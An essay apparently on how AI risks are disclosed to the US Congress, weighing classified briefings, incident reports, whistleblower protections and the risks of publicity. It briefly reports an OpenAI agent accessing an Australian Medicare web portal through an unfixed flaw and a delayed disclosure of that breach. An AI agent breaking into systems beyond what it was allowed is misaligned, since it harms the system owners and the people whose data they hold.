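In a classified briefing, officials can give members of the US Congress details that would be dangerous to publish. Members don't need a security clearance, but their staff do. Officials can also answer in writing and put the secret part in a separate classified annex, which the five senators who wrote to the administration in August were willing to accept. A member who learns only from the annex that a model is dangerous can vote accordingly, but can't explain the vote to constituents or ask an independent expert who lacks clearance whether the officials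 are right.

Incident reports can give legislators the basic facts without a secret briefing. California requires developers to report serious safety incidents to its emergency-services office, which must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. The summary would show whether incidents were becoming more common, but not which company was responsible. Congress has no comparable federal system. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reports to Congress and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies could win support from large majorities in both parties.

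Protected disclosures matter most when a company has not reported a problem. California's law protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but it doesn't give them the same protection if they go to a newspaper. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Intelligence employees and contractors can bring urgent concerns to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general, but someone who works only for an AI company can't.

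Congress can also summon company staff and question them under oath. Wiblin suggests asking which models the companies are training now and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. He favours slowing AI development, but both questions would be just as useful to a legislator who doesn't. Executives can answer them only to the extent that their company has run the tests and kept records.

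### Panic, attackers and elections

Publicity helps attackers most when it explains how to exploit an unfixed flaw. The Australian government could have announced the breach on September 11 without naming the portal or describing the flaw. Some hackers might still have started searching government websites, so it was reasonable to wait four days for the agency to take the portal offline. OpenAI waited a month, and the same reason doesn't justify that delay.

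The fear of panic has some basis too, since the cryptographic warnings in late November and early December unsettled cryptocurrency markets. But vague statements caused part of that alarm by leaving investors unsure which systems were affected. In Australia, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles could tell people what the agent had accessed and that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The reported response was a government taskforce and anger at OpenAI. This is a weak test of the panic argument, because the breach was minor.

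Secrecy also affects which policies win support. Wiblin believes that the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned about the dangers of AI, did more than anything else to persuade Congress to act. If he is right, legislators responded to the dangers they heard about, which may not have been the most serious. Publishing only frightening incidents could also distort policy, so legislators need to know how often agents run without trouble and how often safeguards work.

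Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, before the release of the NSA's cryptographic warning and the government report on chatbots that helped to plan attacks. There is no evidence that anyone timed either release around the election. But the administration was still withholding its framework for reviewing AI models, so voters could not ask candidates whether they supported its terms.
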